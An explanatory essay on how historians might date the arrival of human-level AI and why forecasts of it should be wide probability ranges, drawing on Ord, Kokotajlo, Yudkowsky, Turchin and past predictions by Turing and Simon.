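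Experts can disagree about whether a test result shows human-level AI. ARC-AGI-3 tests an AI on unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. By his standard, the first working example of AGI has yet to be built.

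### The *Nature* comment and its critics

The fullest case that AGI has already arrived is the February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues. They begin with a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance in each. They do not require mastery of every area, a humanlike design or superhuman abilities. They also do not require speed or profitability, which they see as possible products of general intelligence rather than part of it.

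Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the view that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but that people can recognise clear cases without one. On this view, the case for a machine's intelligence builds up from evidence of its behaviour, as it does when people judge one another. Its replies to several objections follow from this. A brain in a vat would still be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require a working body. A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year, so slow learning doesn't count against a machine.

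If they are right, AGI existed by February 2026, but they don't say when it arrived. Their evidence built up over at least a year. Erika Johnson notes that in a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of typed conversations, more often than they chose the real humans. That July, AI reached gold-medal performance in the mathematics olympiad, an achievement in the comment's expert tier. A historian who adopted these criteria would probably date the transition to about 2025.

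*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replies that the comment lowers the standard for AGI. The term originally meant performing reliably in unfamiliar situations and pursuing goals, and high test scores establish neither. The paper describes an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but people hesitated when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while the models remained confident.

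They also discount AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, which they attribute to quickly searching and recombining known methods. They add that some of those problems had stayed open only because few people had worked on them. That can't be true of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to prove nine months after the *Nature* comment. Their point about reliability has held up better, since Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on a leading test of computer use.

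Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the comparison with people is unfair because engineers know how language models work. In Vannacci's view, predicting the next piece of text is enough to explain what a model does, so nobody needs to suppose that it understands anything. Establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain. This standard seems too strong. A machine's behaviour always has some explanation in its mechanism, so engineers who understood their machine completely could never show that it was intelligent. Engineers are also far from understanding language models completely. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, says that researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

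In the discussion at Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin observed that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle handle any typed conversation without being intelligent, so behaviour alone cannot show that a system is intelligent. In the same discussion, Daniel Story noted that the comment defines AGI by the tasks humans can do, yet calls it human-centred bias to insist on physical tasks. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the whole argument to functionalism, the theory that a mind is whatever behaves and functions like one. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the comment's question than to its answer, and says that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same.

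Maudlin's objection matters a great deal for deciding whether machines think, but less for dating human-level AI, as long as the threshold is matching people at intellectual work. A historian of work could identify the year when machines began to do accountants' jobs without deciding whether the machines understood accounting.

### The start of measurable effects

Economic historians often date a transition by when output, wages or prices began to change, rather than by when the first machine appeared. The Industrial Revolution is the standard case, and they have argued about it for well over a century.

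Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures made the term "Industrial Revolution" popular in English in the 1880s, dated the revolution's start to 1760. T. S. Ashton's *The Industrial Revolution, 1760–1830* (1948) starts in the same year. John Nef argued in the 1930s that large-scale industry had already grown rapidly in Britain between 1540 and 1640. W. W. Rostow, in *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), confined Britain's "take-off" to the two decades from 1783 to 1802.

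Historians continued to disagree as their statistics improved. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that British output per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1801 and 1831. Nicholas Crafts reworked the figures in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985) and got about 0.5%, which left no sudden take-off that a historian could date. The date also depends on which measure a historian uses. Robert Allen showed in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British workers' real wages stagnated during the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker rose, so a historian of living standards might date the start of the revolution two generations later than a historian of cotton mills would.

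A machine's effects can come long after its invention. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Crafts found in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830 and that its largest contribution came after 1850.

Historians' own times also influence their choices. David Cannadine, in *The Present and the Past in the English Industrial Revolution* (1984), traced how accounts of the period followed the worries of the day. Late Victorians alarmed by poverty wrote about the social damage industrialization had done. In the 1950s and 1960s, when governments wanted to help poor countries develop, historians treated the Industrial Revolution as a model of economic growth. Historians of AI may similarly choose a date that fits AI's effects on their own society.

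AI's earliest measurable effects may be on AI research. Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Aidan Clark of OpenAI described Astra as the company's first release for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training. A historian who dates the transition by AI's role in building better AI could therefore choose 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a stricter criterion in 2024. He said that a system materially better at AI research than all of OpenAI would feel like an important break.

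Historians who date the transition by its effects on the whole economy would choose a later date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to stand out in national statistics. The estimate predates the models of 2026 and may prove far too low. But if it is roughly right, historians won't be able to detect AI's arrival in growth figures from the 2020s. The thresholds that Toby Ord uses for transformative AI, such as half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, also lie in the future.

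### A conventional event

Textbook writers often mark a long change with one striking event so that students can remember the date. They date the fall of the Western Roman Empire to 476, when the general Odoacer deposed the emperor Romulus Augustulus. That date describes the change poorly, because Rome had already lost most of its western provinces, the government in Constantinople recognised another western emperor until 480, and the eastern empire lasted until 1453.

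People in 476 seem not to have noticed that the western Roman empire had ended. The historian Arnaldo Momigliano called its fall the fall of an empire without noise. *A.D. 476: The Manufacture of a Turning Point* (Brian Croke, 1983) traces the date's importance to sixth-century writers in Constantinople. The earliest surviving chronicle to say that the western empire perished in 476 dates from about forty years later.

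Historians date the end of the Middle Ages differently depending on what they study. A political historian might choose the fall of Constantinople in 1453, while a historian of books might choose Gutenberg's Bible, printed around 1455. Columbus's voyage of 1492 suits a history of exploration, and Luther's protest of 1517 suits a history of religion. Averaging the four dates gives 1479, which doesn't correspond to any of these events.

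Historians already have several candidate dates for the transition to human-level AI, much as they use 476 for the fall of the Western Roman Empire. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of Astra. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and two days later Elon Musk declared that undeniable superintelligence had arrived, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

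The publicity an event receives is a poor guide to whether historians will later consider it important. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov made headlines around the world in 1997, but chess then lost much of its standing as a measure of thought. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, although the test had been the best-known standard for machine intelligence since 1950. The article also suggests that people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike. A historian using the standards of 1995 would therefore choose an earlier event than one using those of 2026. Siegler doubts there will be a single moment when everything changes, and says such moments belong in films.

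### A period with no single date

Some historians don't assign the end of an era to a single year. Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971) treats roughly the years 150 to 750 as a distinct period, so the ancient world ends over centuries and 476 is one event in that process. Jacques Le Goff argued in *Must We Divide History into Periods?* (2014) that the European Middle Ages lasted until the middle of the eighteenth century and that the Renaissance was only one of several revivals within them, so on his view neither 1453 nor 1492 marks the end of a period.

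Altman expects the arrival of AGI to be hard to date. In a recording from OpenAI's 2024 developer day, published by the technology podcast Latent Space, he predicted a blurry period along a smooth exponential curve and said that most people looking back probably wouldn't agree on when the milestone was reached. He added that he had once thought of the Turing test as a very clear milestone, but it went by and no one cared. In July 2026 he said that humanity was already in "the singularity", the supposed point at which AI transforms everything, but that no single moment had been the turning point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Two months later, Brockman suggested that people may look back on one model, which fits badly with Altman's view. But Siegler reports that Altman, too, spoke of Astra then as a moment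 people might remember.

In the Forethought essay, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside to describe how such a period might end. The hikers can't say when they entered or left the cloud, but they eventually all agree that they are above it and must have passed through it. The clear air above the cloud is superintelligence, AI far beyond any human. If Ord is right, people may agree that AI has passed the human level before they agree on when it got there. Ord sets the bar for AGI somewhat higher than Chen and colleagues do, but he accepts that it is already debatable whether AI has entered the cloud.

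A historian can date a transition like this by the last time almost nobody thought it had happened and the first time almost nobody denied it. For AGI, the first date is probably late 2022, just before ChatGPT. The second has not come, so the transition has lasted at least four years. It roughly matches Hall's diahuman phase, which he also thought had no exact beginning or end.

### Dating by decree

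People who need an exact date can appoint someone to declare it. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this with AGI, and billions of dollars depended on the declaration.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived, so the two companies needed a way to tell when it had. OpenAI's charter defined AGI only as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the attempts to find a firmer definition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would exist when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

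That definition was much easier to check than the charter's, but it had little to do with human ability. A company could earn $100 billion from narrow software, or build a machine that matched every expert and lose money on it.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if AGI came earlier. The announcement did not include the standard the panel would apply.

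Expert panels can date a vague change when they agree on what to measure. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research dates recessions in the United States by looking at employment, income and similar figures. It waits until the evidence is clear, and announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. Geologists had less success with the Anthropocene, a proposed epoch of human influence on the Earth. In March 2024 a panel voted 12 to 4 against starting it in 1952. Many geologists who opposed the proposal accepted that humans had transformed the planet, but thought the change had begun long before 1952 and had no single start. An AGI panel without agreed measures would probably have similar trouble settling on a date.

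It never had to face the problem. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its licence through 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Willison took the wording to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder reported the same. The two companies had strong financial reasons to define AGI but found it easier to use fixed dates.

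Brockman declared the AGI era less than five months later. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the panel, whose answer could have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

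### Whether such a date is worth forecasting

A forecast of the date may seem pointless if historians with full knowledge would still disagree about it. No result could prove the forecaster wrong, because she could always choose a dating rule that fitted her prediction. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that AGI has no stable definition against which to judge a claim like Brockman's. Altman has called the term irrelevant.

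The objection is correct that a vague forecast cannot be scored, which is why forecasting sites write exact tests. But such a forecast may still carry information. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but almost none place it in the twelfth or twentieth century. A British landowner in 1700 who learned that machines would transform the country between 1760 and 1850 would have known something valuable, even if he could not have said which year would count as the start.

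Plans also depend more on particular consequences of AI than on whether a system counts as AGI. Bauschard, who writes about education, argues that an AI can undermine the assumptions behind schooling without meeting every philosopher's definition of AGI. A school needs to know when pupils will have a machine that can do any homework, while a finance ministry needs to know when income from wages will fall. Both questions have clearer answers than "when will AGI arrive?", and the two dates may be twenty years apart.

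The objection grows stronger as the date approaches. A forecaster in 1990 could leave "human-level AI" vague without much harm, but one writing in December 2026 has to say which event she means.

### How much the choice of rule adds to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the date future historians will give for the arrival of human-level AI. She doesn't know which rule they will use to choose the date, so she gives each possible rule a weight.

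| Rule | Weight | Date historians would write |
|---|---|---|
| First working example | 20% | Late 2022, when ChatGPT came out |
| Conventional event | 50% | The launch of the first AI that can do any office job as well as an ordinary worker |
| Measurable effects | 30% | Ten years after that launch |

She thinks the launch is equally likely at any moment from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036. To combine the rules, she multiplies each one's cumulative probability by its weight and adds the results. By the end of 2031, for example, the launch has a 50% chance of having happened. She gives the launch a 50% weight, so it contributes 25 points, and the 20 points on ChatGPT bring the total to 45%.

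| By the end of | Chance the launch has happened | Chance historians' date has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0% | 20% |
| 2027 | 10% | 25% |
| 2031 | 50% | 45% |
| 2032 | 60% | 50% |
| 2035 | 90% | 65% |
| 2036 | 100% | 70% |
| 2043 | 100% | 91% |
| 2046 | 100% | 100% |

Her 80% interval for the launch alone runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, which is eight years. For the historians' date, it runs from late 2022 to the late summer of 2043, which is nearly 21 years. Not knowing the rule adds almost 13 years to the interval but moves her median date by only one year, from the end of 2031 to the end of 2032. Publishing only the median would therefore hide nearly all of the difference. The historians' interval also begins in the past, which would be impossible if everyone agreed that the event had not happened yet.

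The size of the addition depends on the weights. If she put only 5% on ChatGPT and moved the other 15 points to the launch, the interval would be about 16 years.

Suppose a second forecaster uses the original weights but spreads the launch evenly over fifty years, from 2027 to 2076. His interval grows from 40 years to about 51.5. The rules add a similar number of years to both forecasts, but his interval becomes less than a third wider, while the first forecaster's becomes more than two and a half times as wide. Someone who expects human-level AI soon therefore has more reason to settle the definition before arguing about the date.

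News about AI could narrow her estimate of the launch, but she could not learn from it which rule historians will prefer, so she would do better to publish a separate timeline for each rule. A government worried about unemployment could then use the timeline for measurable effects, which has an 80% interval from the end of 2037 to the end of 2045, and ignore the 20% chance that historians will choose a chatbot from 2022.

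## Why the forecast should be a range

A forecaster who has chosen one threshold and one event still has to decide how widely to spread her probabilities. In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should spread them over decades, which he calls having broad timelines. He thinks the evidence is too thin for confidence in either "short" or "long" timelines, though people usually argue for one or the other and welcome new evidence that favours their side.

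### Ord's argument

His first premise is that informed people disagree by decades. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, put his median date for the full automation of remote work at 2045. Some of that gap exists because the two men had different thresholds in mind. But in 2023 Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time, and their medians still differed widely.

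The second premise is that none of these experts is clearly a better judge than the rest. Anyone who picks a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that an equally well-informed opponent has judged better, although between equals that should happen half the time. They also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to weigh all their evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that too few forecasts of this kind have reached their target dates to judge anyone's reliability by track record.

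Third, many experts are very unsure. Ord cites leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. The three forecasts of remote work had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlapped a good deal. He thinks it would be reasonable for a reader to simply average them.

Averaging forecasts can produce a wider range than any of the individual forecasts. Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and another spreads his evenly over the twenty years from 2037 to 2056. Their 80% intervals are 8 and 16 years long. Someone who trusts them equally and averages their forecasts gets an 80% interval of 24 years, from the end of 2028 to the end of 2052.

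Ord concludes that a narrow forecast requires knowledge that nobody has. The second premise is the easiest to doubt, because a researcher who has seen a company's unreleased models may be a better judge than an outsider. The argument also supports a wide range more strongly than any particular median. A forecaster who counts only the heads of AI companies as her equals will get an earlier median than one who includes academic researchers, and Ord's premises don't specify whom to include.

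His distribution is even wider than Kokotajlo's. Both date from early 2026, and Forethought's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if its goals were hostile, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress |
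| 10% date | 2027 | About 2029 |
| Median date | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90% date | After 2050 | About 2126 |

The medians are eight years apart, but each man thought the other's dates were plausible. Ord gave about a 20% chance of arrival within five years, and Kokotajlo gave 24% to dates after January 2037. Some of the difference again comes from the threshold, because Ord's requires AI to have changed the world and Kokotajlo's requires only that the AI exist.

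Forecasters revise these numbers often. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published two weeks after Ord's essay, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Ord has changed his forecast less, and gave the same median and much the same interval in a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026).

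### Why the late tail is so long

Both distributions stretch much further after the median than before it, partly because halving the rate of progress delays arrival by more than doubling the rate brings it forward. Suppose human-level AI needs four more orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in method. If developers gain one order of magnitude a year, arrival takes four years. At two a year it takes two years, and at half of one it takes eight.

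The forecaster doesn't know the distance either. The table gives the years to arrival if the distance might also be half as long or twice as long.

| Orders of magnitude still needed | At 2 a year | At 1 a year | At 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
| 4 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| 8 | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |

If the nine cases are equally likely, the median is four years. The earliest case is three years before the median and the latest is twelve years after.

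The rate may also fall over time. A discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog gives this as one reason its forecasts lean toward later dates, since compute and the number of human researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years. Ord adds that some of the recent growth came from companies increasing their spending and switching existing chip production to AI, which they can't do indefinitely. If developers gain one order of magnitude a year for four years and half an order a year after that, a distance of four orders still takes four years, but a distance of six takes eight years instead of six.

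Nobody has found a reliable way to measure how far AI is from human level. One common method extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they don't know what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will keep steepening, which can lead to vastly different dates. Similarly, Ord says that once AI has mastered the current benchmarks, there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten.

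The latest dates in the range come from the possibility that present methods will never reach human-level AI. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that present methods will reach it within ten years, with every moment in that period equally likely. She might give the other 30% to the possibility that it requires a new idea, which researchers have a 3% chance of finding each year.

Her median is a little under six and a half years away and depends mostly on the first possibility. That possibility's 70 points are all used up after ten years, so the 90% date comes when only 10 of the other 30 points remain. At 3% a year, that takes 36 years. Her 80% interval therefore runs from about 1.3 to 36 years, even though she thinks AI will probably arrive within seven. Someone less confident in present methods, or in researchers' chances of finding the new idea, could easily reach Ord's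 hundred years.

Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose, but many published timelines assume they won't. A forecaster who wants to predict the actual date has to include this possibility, which can only extend her range at the late end.

### What a single date leaves out

Ord shows what is lost by dividing Kokotajlo's distribution among American presidential terms.

| Presidential term | Chance of arrival |
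|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

The median, 2030, falls in the second term, which is also the term when human-level AI is most likely to arrive. But an official who planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. She would have nothing ready if AI arrived sooner, and if it arrived later, she would have passed over slower projects that might have worked better.

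A plan would also have to deal with different conditions depending on when transformative AI arrives. Ord expected that if it came by 2028, the political leaders, companies and technology would be roughly those of early 2026. By 2035, he thought, a financial crash might have removed some of the leading AI companies, China might have built its own advanced chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might have made the public much keener to regulate AI. A policy that depends on who runs the White House or which company is ahead could be useless by then.

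A single date also makes people misjudge long projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 numbers, it would keep a little under half. Either loss could be worth accepting if the alternative were a quick project with a tenth of the effect. Someone who took Ord's median as the date would think a fifteen-year project worthless, because it would finish in 2041, after that date. On his full distribution, the project has nearly an even chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

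Public trust also suffers when a named year passes without the predicted AI. Ord remarks that academics may mean a median when they name a year, but most people hear a deadline. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, yet he gave a 73% chance that it would end without the AI he was forecasting. A forecaster who gave reporters only that year would therefore look wrong nearly three times out of four, even if her probabilities were exactly right. If she gave the median instead, she would still look wrong half the time. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but many news outlets reported its scenario as a firm prediction, so Ord expected some loss of trust in 2027.

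In the July interview, Ord said that the best short answer to "when?" is "we don't know". But a minister may take that answer as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares the situation to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava. These would take too long to help if the volcano erupted this year, but could save the town if it erupted in ten.

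Sarma and colleagues give governments similar advice. The RAND study recommends preparing for early AGI the way military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. It also suggests choosing in advance which observations would force a change of plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects by itself or doing more than half of AI research. This lets a government start with a wide range of dates and respond quickly as the evidence comes in.

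### Whether doubt justifies a wide range

Ord presents wide timelines as the humble choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already attacked a cruder version of that idea in an imaginary dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021). A 2020 report from the foundation Open Philanthropy gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, which Yudkowsky expected sooner. In the dialogue, a character called Humbali tells him that he might be wrong. Humbali argues that earlier forecasts pack more probability into each year, so a humbler man would spread his probability over more years, which would move his median later, towards 2050.

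Yudkowsky answers that this reasoning would also justify an overconfident forecast. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so a forecaster who claimed to know nothing else might guess that it would take about another 50,000. Her distribution would be very wide, yet it would give roughly a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. A wide range of dates can therefore imply great confidence about whether AGI will arrive by a particular date. A forecaster might be wrong in either direction, so she can't tell from that possibility alone whether to move her forecast earlier or later.

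Humbali then says that doubters should fall back on a base rate, a standard estimate to use when they have no better knowledge. Yudkowsky asks why that estimate should be 2050. He considers 2050 another guess, based on reasoning he has already rejected, and thinks Humbali picked it because people he respects believe it. Prediction markets have since moved to the 2030s, so a forecaster who deferred to the respectable view in 2020 would now have to defer to a different one.

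The reply is a convincing argument against widening a forecast merely to seem modest. But Ord's case rests on a specific disagreement among informed people as well as the possibility of error, and the long tail rests on specific unknowns, such as the rate of progress and the distance left. The two men mainly disagree about Ord's second premise. Yudkowsky didn't regard the people who disagreed with him as his equals on this subject, and said that their existence alone was no argument. Anyone else who says this needs to show why they know better than the people who disagree with them.

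Yudkowsky didn't argue for a narrow range either. He declined to name a median, and thought nobody could expect good warning of the date until about two years beforehand, if then. He criticized Open Philanthropy's report for putting wide intervals around estimates from a method he considered worthless. Scott Alexander (2022), reviewing the dispute, noted that the report's estimates of the compute needed to train a human-level AI differed by a factor of a hundred quadrillion.

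The main argument for an earlier date is that new techniques will make human-level AI much cheaper to build, as Yudkowsky expected. But present techniques might also fail to produce it, and the world would then have to wait, perhaps for decades, for someone to have the right idea. Yudkowsky thought the first effect would probably be stronger. A forecaster who can't tell which is stronger has a good reason, based on how AI might develop rather than on modesty, to extend her range in both directions.

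### Planning for the earliest date

Alexey Turchin thinks we should look at the early end of the range rather than the middle. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021), he compares AI to a bridge. An engineer needs to know the earliest date on which the bridge might fall, because people will be on it before the average date. Similarly, safety researchers who prepare for the median date of a dangerous AI will be too late in half of all cases.

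He proposes planning for the date by which the probability of human-level AI reaches 5%. In a large survey of AI researchers, that probability grew by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018, reaching 5% in 2022. In 2021 he conceded that some of the earliest dates had clearly failed, and moved his own estimate of the earliest date to around 2025. That year has also passed without an AI catastrophe on the scale he feared. An event with a 5% chance usually doesn't happen, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows how easily the public could mistake an earliest date for a prediction.

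Turchin is right that a median is a poor guide for protecting against disaster. But finding his 5% date still requires a range, because it is one point on a distribution and no one can find it without estimating the rest. The choice of 5% also depends on the stakes. A government might reasonably plan for the 1% date if it feared human extinction, and for the median if it were only deciding when to retrain its staff.

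The whole distribution helps in deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $100 billion of damage if it were in place when AI arrived. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival in the first year, so by his forecast the safeguard would prevent an average of $10 billion of damage that year. Ord spread his first 10% over about three years, so by his it would prevent an average of about $3.3 billion a year over that period. Both forecasts would justify buying the safeguard at once, even though their medians differ by eight years.

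Planning only for the earliest date would be a mistake. Turchin himself accepts that this leaves very little time to prepare, and that rushed action could harm slower work that would do more good. Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to early arrival, but that people who work on AI safety may already give it too much. A commenter on the Forethought essay disagrees with him about AI safety workers, because work meant for an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work meant for a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. That is a good reason to lean towards early dates, though it applies to some kinds of work more than others. For example, a method for monitoring AI will still be useful in 2040, but an agreement with this year's leading company may not be.

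### How to score a wide range

Intervals alone reward vagueness. Ord's range of 2029 to 2126 seems impossible to prove wrong, because if AI arrived within it, he could say that the range had included the date, and if it didn't, he could point to the 20% probability he had left outside. A *scoring rule* removes this reward by grading the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened.

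One standard rule scores a forecast by taking the logarithm, here to base 2, of the probability it gave to the year that proved correct. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose one forecaster puts 18% on each year from 2027 to 2031 and spreads her remaining 10% evenly over the 45 years from 2032 to 2076. A second, wider forecast puts 2% on each of the same fifty years.

| Year of arrival | Narrow forecaster's probability | Score | Wide forecaster's probability | Score |
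|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 18% | −2.5 | 2% | −5.6 |
| 2050 | 0.22% | −8.8 | 2% | −5.6 |

If AI arrives in 2029, the wide forecaster scores lower than the narrow one because he gave that year only a ninth of the probability she did. If it arrives in 2050, their positions are reversed, and she scores lower by the same amount. So the narrow forecaster can expect the better score if the true chance of arrival by 2031 is above 50%, and the wide forecaster can if it is below. If she had given 2050 no probability and AI arrived that year, her score would be minus infinity, which is the rule's penalty for calling something impossible that then happens.

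Under this rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. If she reports a narrower or wider range than she believes, her score will be lower on average.

The rule has practical limits because human-level AI will arrive at most once, and one result can't distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. The late part of Ord's range will also stay untested for decades. People can get results sooner by scoring forecasts of smaller steps, such as next year's benchmark scores, and the RAND study recommends tournaments for this purpose. Yudkowsky similarly thought that anyone whose model could really give the date of AGI should also be able to make bold and correct predictions about the next few years. Repeated failure at those predictions would be a good reason to stop listening to a forecaster, though success wouldn't prove that the forecaster was right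 about the 2040s.

### Whether to narrow the range now

Ord's essay is nine months old, and some forecasters think recent events have made it out of date. In November 2026 the research group METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Within days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In March, Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching that threshold by January 2029 at only 28%.

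This is a large change, but it leaves each of them with a 35% to 65% chance of a later date. Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure. In his newsletter, thezvi, he puts the chance that AI replaces human researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows and any plan that fails if the replacement doesn't happen that year.

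In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts the measurements behind the early dates. Those measurements come from tidy test problems that a computer can mark, but new data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence for faster progress. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important parts from METR's published report, and METR's Cotra agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

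If progress has doubled in speed, some parts of the range shorten much more than others. The forecaster described earlier gave a 70% chance that present methods will succeed within ten years and a 30% chance that the world needs a new idea. If she now thinks present methods would take five years at most, her median falls from about 6.4 years to 3.4. Her 90% date stays 36 years away, because it depends entirely on how soon someone has the new idea.

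That date would be earlier if AI also made new ideas come faster. If researchers' yearly chance of finding the missing idea rose from 3% to 6%, the wait would fall to about 18 years. Ord said in July that AI had sped up programming but hadn't yet shown that it could invent new designs for AI or pick out the important problems. Evidence that it can do so would justify cutting the late end of the range. Faster progress on existing tests mainly justifies moving probability into the next few years, which alone would make the median earlier but leave the tail almost as long.

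## How past forecasts and their ranges have fared

Whether to narrow a range now depends partly on how accurate earlier ranges were. If a forecaster's 80% intervals are well calibrated, about eight in ten outcomes should fall inside them. Checking this requires many events that have already happened, and people still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller milestones, such as winning a game, passing an exam or earning a certain amount of revenue.

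### Three famous dates

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. He gave no probability that this forecast was right. No program came close in 2000. GPT-4.5 passed easily in March 2025, 25 years late. Turing told the BBC in 1952 that a machine would need at least a hundred years to pass a harder version of the test, with no questions barred.

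Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still can't do most housework, so his 1985 deadline was at least 41 years too early. He had also been too optimistic about chess, a much narrower ability. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world championship within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until Deep Blue did in 1997, 39 years later.

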